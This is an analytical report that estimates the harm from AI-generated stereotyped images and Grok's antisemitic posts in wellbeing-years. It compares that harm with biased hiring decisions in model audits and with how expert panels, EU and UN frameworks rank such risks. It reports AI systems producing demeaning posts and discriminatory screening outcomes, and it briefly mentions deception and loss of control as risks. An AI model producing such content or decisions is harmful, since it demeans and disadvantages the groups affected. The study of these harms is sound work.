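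Television research limits how large e, the shift in beliefs per harmful picture, can plausibly be. The high inputs give 50 billion harmful viewings. If two billion people shared them equally, each would see 25 harmful pictures, and at 0.01 standard deviations per picture, their beliefs would shift by 0.25 standard deviations. That already exceeds the gap of about 0.2 between heavy and light television viewers, so a higher e would be hard to believe. The high value of k assumes that if everyone held job stereotypes one standard deviation stronger, women would lose the full half point that separates people who perceive more discrimination from those who perceive less.

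The middle inputs give 600 million harmful viewings and a loss of about 270 wellbeing-years, or £3.5 million. Distress accounts for about 23 of those wellbeing-years and changed beliefs for about 247. The low inputs give a loss of 0.001 wellbeing-years, equivalent to one person losing one point of wellbeing for eleven hours. The high inputs give a loss of 125 million wellbeing-years, or £1.6 trillion.

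Counting each of the 300 million harmful viewings by women as a half-point loss would have given 150 million wellbeing-years, more than half a million times the middle estimate. Most of that total would come from treating a glance at a picture as equivalent to a year of discrimination.

### Sixteen hours of demeaning posts

The short case resembles Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. N counts only the demeaning posts, so p is 100%. The number of such posts and their average audience are both guesses. One Grok reply had about 94,000 views in a screenshot that Gizmodo published, but journalists usually choose posts that have spread widely, so 94,000 is a high value for the average.

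| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, demeaning posts | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | Assumed |
| v, viewers per post | 1,000 | 10,000 | 94,000 | High value measured for one post, otherwise assumed |
| a, share of viewers upset | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | Population shares known, the rest assumed |
| d, distress of each | 0.4 points for 10 minutes | 0.8 points for 3 hours | 2 points for 1 week | Strength adapted from experiments, time assumed |
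| e, shift in belief | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Assumed |
| t, duration of the shift | 1 hour | 3 days | 1 year | As for the pictures |
| k, loss through treatment | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.04 | Assumed |

Jews are about 0.2% of the world's population and 2% of Americans, so a is low even if nearly every Jewish viewer is upset, and k is low because few people bear the consequences of each changed belief. Hostility towards Jews presumably does more damage than a belief about who works as a programmer, so k allows for a loss of up to two points per Jewish person if the whole society moved by one standard deviation. The middle value of d is 0.00027 wellbeing-years, the same as the rough estimate of the harm from one incident of discrimination.

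With the middle inputs, five million viewings upset 25,000 Jewish viewers, who lose about 7 wellbeing-years between them. Changed beliefs add another 2, bringing the total loss to about 9 wellbeing-years, or £120,000. The low inputs give less than 0.001 wellbeing-years and the high inputs about 900,000, or £12 billion.

Even the sign of e is uncertain here. Nazi radio made listeners less antisemitic in some parts of Germany, and posts that nearly everyone condemns could have the same effect. A negative e would count as a benefit to set against the distress, which may trouble anyone who thinks the posts were simply wrong.

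### What drives the spread

The estimates span about eleven orders of magnitude for the pictures and nine for the posts. These are the widest possible ranges, because their endpoints require every input to be at its lowest or highest at once. If the errors are independent and each input's range has a nine in ten chance of containing the truth, the total for the pictures probably lies between 5 and 100,000 wellbeing-years, which is still a range of more than four orders of magnitude.

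Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty. For the pictures, the duration of the change in belief matters most. The total is 26 wellbeing-years if the change lasts an hour and about 30,000 if it lasts a year. The number of pictures changes the total by a factor of 100, and the size of the change in belief by a factor of about 50. The share of women who are upset, which gets much of the attention in arguments about offence, changes the total by less than a factor of two.

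For the posts, the total depends most on the distress of each upset viewer. Raising that input from its low to its high value moves the total from about 2 to about 960. Most of this range also comes from duration, because the length of the distress varies by a factor of 1,000 and its strength by a factor of five.

Another audit would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. Knowing p exactly for pictures of people at work would reduce the uncertainty by only a factor of ten. An experiment with a long follow-up could reduce it far more, even if it measured e no better than existing experiments do.

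### Comparing the order with the courts'

With the middle inputs, the estimated harm from the pictures is 30 times that from the posts. Under the European Court of Human Rights' factors, the posts are clearly worse, because only they would have a good chance of reaching the severity threshold.

Much of this disagreement disappears when we compare losses per person instead of totals. Each upset viewer of a post loses about 36 times as much as each upset viewer of a picture. The average loss across the whole group, including people who saw nothing, is about eight times as large for Jews as for women. The pictures cause a larger total loss only because there are so many of them and women are half of humanity. A judge deciding how serious a statement is has no reason to scale its harm by these numbers.

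The ranking of the totals could also easily change. If people make 100 million pictures a year instead of a billion, and the change in belief lasts an hour instead of three days, the loss from the pictures falls below 3 wellbeing-years, which is less than the loss from the posts.

The Vento bands cover injury to feelings, so only the distress term is comparable with them. On the high inputs, an upset viewer's distress is valued at about £1.20 for a picture and £500 for a post. The bands run from £1,300 to £62,900, so both values fall below the smallest award, and the post is valued above the picture, as a tribunal would expect. This is a weak check because almost any sensible guess about a few minutes of annoyance would pass it, and it would catch only enormous errors.

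### Wrongs that nobody feels

If a chatbot tells a man who already despises Roma that they are all thieves, and no Roma person ever learns of it, then a and e are both zero, and so is H. On the standing view the output is still a wrong, but even a better measure of distress would not detect it.

This is a good objection to treating H as the whole of the harm, but a weaker one to calculating H, because an analyst can report the wrongs separately. For effects that have no price, HM Treasury tells officials to give numbers if they can, such as the number of species a project harms, and to describe the effects in words if they can't. A report on a chatbot could likewise give the number of openly demeaning outputs next to the wellbeing-years, without adding them together.

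Someone choosing between the two problems can ask how much weight a dignitary wrong would need to change the decision, a method HM Treasury calls switching point analysis. On the middle inputs, the pictures do about 260 wellbeing-years more harm than the posts. If the pictures involve no dignitary wrong, the 500 posts would be worse if each wrong counted for more than about half a wellbeing-year, or £6,800. People can disagree about whether it does.

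Some people will reject even this question, because it assumes that enough extra life satisfaction could make up for treating a group as vermin. They can use a threshold instead. A developer would have to prevent openly demeaning outputs whatever the value of H, and would use H only to prioritize among milder problems. But this approach gives no guidance on how much to spend on preventing the last few slurs in a billion outputs, when the same money could fix something else.

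### Counting each harm once

The formula's terms can easily overlap. If an employer sees skewed pictures, comes to think of programmers as men and turns a woman down, her loss belongs in k. An analyst who then adds an estimate of lost jobs from another source counts her loss twice. HM Treasury gives a similar warning about a youth programme that includes volunteering and helps people find work. Officials may count the wellbeing participants gain from volunteering during the programme, but not later wellbeing gains from employment if they have already counted the employment itself.

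Distress can also be counted twice. The research on discrimination that limits k already includes how people feel when others treat them badly, so d should cover only the reaction to the output itself. Wellbeing-years and years of healthy life overlap too, since depression lowers both. An estimate that lists dignitary wrongs separately should base d only on the distress people felt, without raising it for how insulting a post was.

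## Comparison with lost jobs, loans and services

The middle estimate of the harm from a year of skewed pictures of people at work is 270 lost wellbeing-years, which is hard to judge without a comparison. The obvious comparison is with allocative harm, because language models also help to screen job applicants, assess borrowers and schedule patients. People disagree about how the two harms are related, and therefore about whether it makes sense to weigh one against the other.

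### How the two harms might be related

Many people give allocative harm priority because it is material and easier to prove. A woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage may have to rent for years. The bank has a record of its decision, but nobody has a similar record of how an AI-generated picture affected her. A regulator with little money can reasonably spend it on harms that inspectors can confirm and fix.

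However, a harm that is easy to prove isn't necessarily larger, and allocative harm is often harder to prove than it looks. A rejected applicant never sees how the employer would have treated an identical person of another race. Researchers can show discrimination across thousands of applications and still not know whether it affected a particular applicant.

Others think that portrayals matter because they lead to lost jobs, loans and services. On this view, the two harms don't need to be weighed against each other, because a portrayal is as bad as the losses it causes. Economists could in principle measure representational harm this way, but the case for caring about portrayals would then depend on whether they cause such losses. If they turned out to cause few, there would be little reason to care about portrayals beyond the distress of the people who noticed them.

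The political philosopher Nancy Fraser defends a different position, that unequal resources and unequal status are separate injustices and neither reduces to the other.

### Parity of participation

Fraser's standard is "parity of participation", which means that all adults can deal with one another as peers. This requires that people have enough material resources to take part in social life independently, and that their society has no institutionalised norms that systematically treat some kinds of people as worth less. Engelmann and Susser apply this theory to generative AI and recount her example of a Black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to stop for him. He has plenty of money but is still treated as worth less. Conversely, a factory worker may lose his job because the company moved production elsewhere, though nobody thought any less of him or his work.

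These cases are good evidence against theories that recognise only one kind of injustice. Some philosophers treat respect as a good that society distributes, like income. Others, such as Axel Honneth, treat economic inequality as a failure to value some people's contributions. Fraser's examples show that economic injustice and disrespect can each occur without the other, though she thinks they usually occur together. For example, women may be both underpaid and shown in sexually objectifying images, and raising their pay wouldn't necessarily change the images.

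Engelmann and Susser conclude that the fault in a harmful portrayal is misrecognition, a failure to treat people as equals, rather than inaccuracy. One of their arguments is that accuracy needs a fixed target, but members of a group disagree about what the group is like. Suppose a developer asks a hundred members of a religious minority to rate generated pictures of a wedding and trains the model on their average rating. The model will then reproduce one version of the tradition and leave out people who practise it differently.

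Fraser's standard also gives grounds to reject some complaints. White supremacists might say that living alongside other races injures their self-esteem, but any remedy would lower someone else's standing. By the same reasoning, an analyst could discount men's discomfort at software that wrongly detected lipstick on a man, if the remedy would reinforce a hierarchy.

An auditor who adopted this standard would have to check whether people take part less as equals after a model becomes common, as well as comparing generated programmers with the workforce. For example, if an AI tutor kept using the name Maria for the struggling student, the auditor could check whether girls called Maria spoke less in class and whether their classmates took their answers less seriously. Researchers could count some of this. The setting would also matter, because the theory concerns institutionalised norms. A skew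 in software that every school in a district has to use might qualify, but the same skew in one picture on someone's phone hardly would.

The main objection is that the theory provides no scale for comparing harms. Fraser wrote that parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method", and that people have to work out what it requires by arguing in public. Engelmann and Susser agree. A regulator could therefore use the theory to conclude that two products both undermine equal standing, but not to determine which is worse or how many refused loans either one equals. Since both of Fraser's conditions are necessary, extra money can't make up for lost standing, and she would probably think it a mistake to look for an exchange rate between them.

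That position is consistent, but a regulator with one team of inspectors still has to decide where to send them. People debating that decision in public would soon ask how many people each problem affects and how badly. Fraser gives a strong reason to think that a portrayal can be unjust even if nobody loses a job over it, but her theory doesn't indicate how large the harm is.

### Whether a model's associations predict its decisions

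The claim that portrayals lead to lost opportunities covers two processes. A model's stereotypes might skew the decisions it makes or recommends, even if nobody sees a portrayal. Or people might see a model's outputs, change their beliefs and treat others worse. Researchers have tested the first process far more often. They call stereotyped associations in the model itself "intrinsic bias" and skewed results when it performs a task "extrinsic bias".

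In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found some of the best evidence linking a model's stereotyped associations to discriminatory decisions. They had GPT-4 pair names such as Julia and Ben with words such as "wedding" and "office", and scored the pairings from −1 to 1, where 1 is fully stereotyped. In the same prompt, GPT-4 then decided, for example, which of the two should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Each one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If a model with no association split its decisions evenly, a model with the full association would make the stereotyped choice about 73% of the time.

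This probably overstates the link in practice. GPT-4 had just written its word pairs, so it may have kept its next answer consistent with them. It also had almost no relevant facts about Julia and Ben, so it had little except the stereotype to base its decision on. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time instead of two, the decisions were less biased.

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven models assign a medical appointment to either a transgender or a cisgender patient. The models mostly paired negative words with "transgender", but most of them favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health care. Most favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, including over transgender men who needed the same care. A general score for negative associations wouldn't have predicted that pattern. When the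 researchers added symptoms of equal urgency to both patients' files, the gaps shrank but didn't disappear, which suggests that relevant facts weaken the bias.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) gave models still more information. It tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. The models first divided 100 points among the kinds of school or university that a person with a given surname might have attended. They then scored detailed applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the same application appearing under different surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high-status education than common surnames, but its application scores for the two groups differed by only 0.01 points.

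Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. In five models, though, the difference in decisions between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, a limit set in advance. The other three showed no clear advantage for elite surnames, although two of those results were imprecise. However, the applications were synthetic and contained clear evidence of merit. A model choosing between two thin CVs might rely more on the name.

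Medical tests are harder to interpret. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, state in their abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices. But the odds ratios in their results are below 1 (0.055 for gender, for example), which means that stronger associations went with *fewer* discriminatory choices. They suggest that obvious stereotypes trigger a model's safety training while subtle ones do not. That is possible, but their result is the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found with the method they adapted, so it could also come from how they coded the answers. Associations and decisions also didn't match in their averages across ten models. Bias about socioeconomic status was strong in associations (0.56) but weakest in decisions (0.12), while bias about religion was low in associations (0.18) but highest in decisions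 (0.40).

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of removing stereotypes from a model, which a correlation can't show. The researchers used three small open models and questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" Before retraining, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave 78% of the probability to "women" and similar stereotyped answers and 22% to the alternatives. Retraining cut this gap from 0.56 to 0.06. The researchers then used the model's representations to predict which people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. Retraining barely changed the gap between the shares of men and women classed as high earners, which went from 0.302 to 0.299.

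The retraining removed about nine-tenths of the measured stereotype but only one-hundredth of the gap in predictions. This is an unfavourable example, since men in the data did earn more and an accurate predictor will reflect that. Most of the fairness measures improved across the other models and datasets, and the overall improvement was statistically significant. On a German credit dataset, however, the gap between men and women more than doubled in one version of the retrained Llama.

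*Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that biases do carry over from a model to its tasks when researchers measure both in the same way, and attributes part of the earlier disagreement, including some of the weak results, to mismatched measures. This is a fair criticism. But the more closely a test of associations resembles the task, the better it will predict the model's decisions, and at some point it would be simpler to test those decisions directly.

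Bias in one kind of text can also be a poor predictor of bias in another. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models on standard tests of gender bias and on three realistic writing tasks, including bedtime stories. The model with the best test score was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the writing tasks. An audit of a model's associations is therefore weak evidence about bias in loan decisions, and possibly in stories as well.

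### What hiring audits have found

The most direct way to measure allocative harm is to give a model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs. For each advertisement, they made four pairs of fictitious applicants, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Each of 14 models judged all 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

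GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. In the 1,396 pairs where it treated the two applicants differently, it chose the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. Economists who sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Four showed no clear gap, and nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, though two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues point out that bias against white or male applicants is unfair too, since anyone who loses an interview because of their name has suffered an allocative harm.

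Their results don't prove that hiring systems are now safe for Black applicants. The models assessed applicants one at a time, a format in which Bai and colleagues found less bias, but a recruiter with 300 applications wants a ranking. The names also came from lists published with famous discrimination experiments, so newer models may have learned to treat them as a sign of a test. And one model is weak evidence about all the models released in 2023.

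Studies with other designs have found different results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements across six models with downloadable weights. Coded exclusionary language greatly lowered the scores of non-white candidates (a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.76), and assertive language lowered women's scores. The main cause was a label stating the candidate's group. Most real applications carry no such label, so this is a harsher test than one that uses names.

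*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to lending and medical triage, with 7,909 decisions from four models. Groups differed consistently only in hiring, where white men's names scored lowest. Those differences were 0.16 to 0.31 times the ordinary variation between repeated runs of the same request, so chance would affect most applicants more than their names would.

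Morla and colleagues also found a statistical trap in their own earlier draft. They had taken the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups and divided it by the difference between two identical runs. The answer was about 2.4, which they read as a substantial disparity. But six random draws are more spread out than two. If the names make no difference at all, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected ratio is

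2.53 / 1.13 ≈ 2.25

where the two numbers are the average ranges of six draws and two draws, in standard deviations. Nearly all of their "disparity" was therefore an artefact. Allocative harm may be easier to count than representational harm, but researchers can still get the count badly wrong.

These audits weaken the claim that a stereotyped model will make stereotyped decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear racial or gender gap in hiring, while the same company's GPT Image 2 drew a man every time it drew someone programming alone. These are different models, but they show that a company can largely fix bias in hiring decisions and still have stereotypes in its images.

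### Losses that a hiring audit can't detect

The other process, in which people see a model's outputs and then treat others differently, doesn't depend on any of these results. An employer might screen applications with fair software and still have an interviewer who thinks of programmers as men, and testing the software wouldn't show which model outputs the interviewer had seen.

Hiring audits also miss people who never apply. If a girl decides from years of seeing pictures that programming isn't for her, she won't apply for programming jobs, and no comparison of matched CVs will include her. This may be the most important way that portrayals keep people out of jobs, and it is also the hardest to measure. Experiments have found small, mostly brief changes in viewers' beliefs, but researchers haven't tracked whether those changes affect real decisions about careers, hiring or loans.

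The distinction affects what a developer should do. If the danger comes from the model's own decisions, the developer can test and correct them before release, whatever images the model produces. If it comes from what people learn from the model, only changing the outputs, or how people see them, will help.

### Injured feelings and lost earnings in the same case

Employment tribunals allow a rare direct comparison, because they often award the same person money for both injured feelings and lost earnings. Angela Vento's award for lost earnings was about nine times her award for injured feelings. She also received £9,000 for psychiatric injury and £5,000 in aggravated damages for her employer's behaviour. If those sums also count as dignitary harm, her award for lost earnings was still about five times the dignitary total.

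In other cases the difference is far greater. Eva Michalak, a hospital consultant in Yorkshire, won about £4.5 million in 2011 for a campaign of sex and race discrimination against her. Only about £30,000 of it was for injured feelings. The total was large mainly because consultants earn a lot and the campaign had left her unlikely to work as a doctor again. A cleaner who went through the same campaign could have received the same £30,000 for her feelings, but much less for lost pay.

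The order can also be reversed. Owen Diaz, a Black lift operator at Tesla's factory in California, sued over racist slurs and a racist cartoon. His compensation was for distress, not lost pay. In 2021 a jury awarded him $6.9 million, which the judge reduced to $1.5 million. Diaz rejected that sum, and in 2023 a second jury awarded him $175,000. Both juries also awarded much larger punitive damages. The first jury's award for distress was about 40 times the second's for the same man, so there is good reason not to treat any such figure as a measurement.

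Britain's Ministry of Justice publishes tribunal awards by type of discrimination, but it doesn't separate compensation for injured feelings from compensation for lost earnings, so the ratio can't be calculated from its figures. A simple example suggests the two amounts may often be close. Someone who earns £30,000 a year and finds an equally good job after six months has lost £15,000, which is near the bottom of the middle Vento band for injury to feelings. A ratio of 150 to 1, as in Michalak's case, is therefore unusual.

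The cases that reach a judgment are also a poor sample of discrimination in general. Most claims end in settlement or withdrawal, and settlements are usually confidential. People are more likely to sue after losing a job than while they still depend on the employer, so a typical award includes lost earnings. Most workers who put up with demeaning remarks and stay don't appear in the records. As a result, financial loss makes up a larger share of the harm in these cases than in discrimination overall.

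The ratio between awards for distress and awards for lost earnings also partly reflects what legislators and judges were willing to allow. In discrimination cases, British tribunals follow guideline amounts for injury to feelings but have no fixed limit on compensation for lost earnings. In the United States, the main federal law on job discrimination caps damages for distress and punitive damages together at $300,000, but doesn't cap back pay.

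### Refused interviews in wellbeing-years

Since the awards can't supply an exchange rate, a rough alternative is to convert refused interviews into wellbeing-years. Take the gap of 2.12 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo, and assume that one interview in ten leads to a job, that each person who misses out spends three extra months unemployed, and that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by half a point. The average loss for each application from a Black candidate is then

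0.0212 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00027 wellbeing-years

At that rate, about a million such applications would match the 270 wellbeing-years in the middle estimate for pictures. A million isn't many for widely used software. According to Gao and colleagues, nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. With a newer model that has no racial gap, the loss would be zero however many people applied.

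The comparison depends on the accuracy of the estimate for pictures. About 19,000 applications would match the total for pictures if it is 5 wellbeing-years, and nearly 400 million would if it is 100,000. The calculation also leaves out what white applicants gain. Because the employer still fills the job, gains and losses across everyone might nearly cancel out, even though the Black applicants have suffered an obvious injustice. The estimate for pictures likewise counts only the losses of the group portrayed.

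Even when the totals match, the losses are distributed very differently. In the hiring example, about 2,100 people each miss out on a job and lose an eighth of a wellbeing-year. With the pictures, a similar total loss is spread across roughly four billion women and girls, most of whom would never notice a difference. Someone who thinks that small losses to many people shouldn't outweigh serious losses to a few would fix the hiring software first, even if the total loss from the pictures were considerably larger.

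## How expert panels, regulators and developers rank these risks

Governments and AI companies have to decide which harms to work on long before anyone can reliably estimate their size. Some ask experts, and others list the risks that developers must assess. In both cases, the position of representational harm depends heavily on how the risks are categorized.

### The survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

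For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. The top risk was "dangerous capabilities", abilities such as deception or weapons development that could help a model, or someone using it, to cause mass harm. Its mean severity was 3.49, tied with two other risks, and experts gave it a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. False information came fifth, with a mean severity of 3.44.

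Representational harm falls under two of the 24 categories, "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" and "exposure to toxic content", which covers hate speech. Neither made the top five, so their means were no higher than 3.44. Yet experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

The means make the risks look closer together than they are. One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm (level 3) and a 30% chance of severe harm (level 4), which works out as

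0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3

That is only slightly below 3.49, even though this expert saw no chance of a catastrophe from discrimination. Averaging the level numbers treats every step between levels as equal, but one step goes from a non-fatal injury to a handful of deaths and another goes beyond a million deaths.

The order of the top five also depends on the points that experts gave to catastrophe. Without them, the remaining points average about 3.08 for dangerous capabilities and 3.21 for false information, so the experts expected more harm from false information, short of a catastrophe.

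Probabilities of catastrophe are the least reliable part of such a survey. People who have to divide points among possible outcomes tend to give each a few, which inflates the probabilities of unlikely ones. A small group can also raise the average considerably. Of the 272 experts, 58 listed toxic content as a field they knew. If six of them gave catastrophe a 50% chance and the rest gave it none, the average would be about 5%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

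Experts rated only the risks in their own fields. A hundred claimed expertise in discrimination and 120 in dangerous capabilities, so comparing the two risks partly means comparing two groups of people. One question avoided this problem by letting everyone choose up to three main concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and neither discrimination nor toxic content was among the five most common answers. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers cautioned against adding the 24 probabilities together because the categories overlap.

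### What the experts had in mind

The discrimination and misrepresentation category covers unequal treatment that results in "unfair outcomes and unfair representation", so it combines allocative harm, such as refused loans, with representational harm, such as stereotyped pictures. Experts who worried about only one of these harms would still have given their points to the combined category.

The experts' comments suggest that most were thinking of allocative harm. Saeri and colleagues published five comments on this category, selected partly because they were representative. The examples include hiring, credit, insurance, health care, criminal justice, immigration and military targeting. Two of the five comments mention misrepresentation in passing, but none describes a harmful portrayal.

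One of these experts expected biased decisions to cost more than $2 billion a year, and doubted that reasonable precautions could keep the cost below $20 billion. At $20 billion a year, the total would reach the study's $100 billion threshold for a financial catastrophe in five years. Discrimination could therefore count as catastrophic because of its financial cost alone, even if AI produced no demeaning pictures.

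The toxic content category is just as mixed, combining hate speech with child sexual abuse material, advice on illegal acts, pornography and swearing. One expert wrote that such content had already led to deaths. Another thought it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years without something like a widespread collapse of institutions. A third objected that most toxic content comes from users who deliberately provoke the model. These points are sensible, but they concern different problems that an average rating lumps together.

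Experts also disagreed about the baseline. In a third category, unequal performance across groups, one expert described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, making them less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths or only those that a realistic alternative would have prevented. Experts who answered differently would have given different ratings to the same facts.

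### A table that works as an exchange rate

To make such different harms comparable, Saeri and colleagues gave the experts a severity rubric, a table that lines up different kinds of harm by severity. Four of its ten columns appear here, shortened.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias | None, or moderately offensive content such as slurs |
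| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Hate speech or harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Coordinated attacks to mass radicalisation |
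| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale | Breakdown of society, such as civil wars |

Each row treats different kinds of harm as about equally bad. An expert who follows the table accepts that systemic discrimination is about as bad as a serious non-fatal injury, and that institutionalised discrimination is about as bad as 1 to 99 casualties. Some people would think this rates discrimination far too severely, and others far too leniently.

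The main weakness of the column on differential treatment is that it doesn't specify how many people are affected, so institutionalised discrimination belongs at level 3 whether it occurs in one small town or a whole country. Suppose, for illustration, that such discrimination lowers the life satisfaction of a million people by half a point for a year. That is a loss of 500,000 wellbeing-years, or £6.5 billion at HM Treasury's value of £13,000 each. A loss of that size belongs at level 4 in the financial column, one level higher than the same harm in the differential treatment column.

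Even the two columns that are easiest to count, casualties and dollars, don't match consistently. At the top of level 3, 99 casualties correspond to $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the top of level 4, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each. At the threshold of level 5, the value is $100,000 per death. Because the implied dollar value of a life varies a hundredfold between levels, there is little reason to trust the dollar value the scale implies for apartheid.

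Saeri and colleagues warn that the descriptions at each level "might not be equivalent", and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they put at level 5, could be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the table on six experts, partly because some existing risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They think fixing the scale would take a separate Delphi study. Even so, an imperfect table is better than letting each expert compare different kinds of harm by a private standard that nobody can check.

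MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, also told the experts to use the highest level that applied when a harm fit several columns. Representational harm can therefore affect a rating only when it is the worst harm that occurs. For example, a system that kills 50 people and also demeans a minority gets the same rating as one that only kills 50 people.

Extreme cases fit clearly into the table, but it is doubtful where mild ones belong. Grok's antisemitic posts would count as hate speech affecting thousands, which is level 2, or level 3 if any of them amounted to incitement. GPT Image 2's pictures of programmers, which all showed men, look like "noticeable bias", which is level 1, though that column covers how a system treats people, not how it portrays them. The two cases rank in the same order under the European Court of Human Rights' factors. But no column describes a mild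 portrayal that reaches hundreds of millions of people, so an expert who thinks such a portrayal does serious damage cannot record that view in the table.

### Europe's list of systemic risks

The ranking of discrimination had legal consequences in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. Independent experts drafted the code, with nearly 1,000 participants.

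Their first draft, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list of systemic risks, next to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a second list of optional risks for companies to consider. Four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

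The drafters reasoned from the Act's definition, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, but discrimination doesn't depend on capability in the same way, since simple models discriminate too. The audits support this point. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white applicants and most of its more capable successors didn't, while GPT Image 2 stereotyped more than some weaker image models did.

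Digital rights groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that companies would have little reason to assess a risk that the Code made optional. They also had a good argument from the text of the Act. Its definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights and takes account of a model's reach, and its preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. Reach matters because the most capable models are often the most popular, so the same skew affects more people when it occurs in one of them.

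The drafters finished the Code on 10 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The final text kept the same four compulsory risks, but it also commits companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and its examples include non-discrimination and hateful content. A company that signs the Code must therefore consider discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

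The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, deal mainly with systems that help to make decisions about people, so an image generator that draws only male programmers would normally fall outside them. No compulsory item on the Code's list covers it either. Supporters of the short list could reasonably say that discrimination belongs under the high-risk rules, but in May 2026 European lawmakers agreed to postpone those rules to 2027, PPC Land reported.

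### The United Nations test of severity

The objectors could also appeal to an older standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company that can't deal with all its effects on human rights at once should begin with the most severe. It judges severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and whether the harm can be put right.

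A harm does not have to be new or depend on advanced capabilities to meet this test. The UN human rights office's guidance adds that one of the three factors alone can make a harm severe, so a very widespread harm could qualify even if its effect on each person were modest.

The skewed pictures of programmers score low on scale and very high on scope. Some of the harm is easier to repair than the rest. A developer can retrain a model within months, but a woman who gave up computing at 14 can't easily get back the career she might have had. Grok's posts were graver and reached fewer people. xAI could delete them, but people who had read them could still remember them. Unlike a death, unfairly losing a job is a grave harm that money can partly repair.

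The test helps identify harms that a list of catastrophes omits, but it can't rank a grave, narrow harm against a mild, widespread one, because the Guiding Principles give the three factors no weights. The test also applies only to harms that affect human rights, and the Strasbourg threshold suggests that a bland stereotype may not. A company could therefore accept the Guiding Principles in full and still decide that they don't apply to its image generator.

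### Two American positions a year apart

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI in July 2024. NIST listed 12 risks in alphabetical order and left each organisation to rank them. One of the 12, "Harmful bias and homogenization", expressly includes representational harms. The guide gives the example of image models that show too few women and members of racial minorities when someone asks for chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges.

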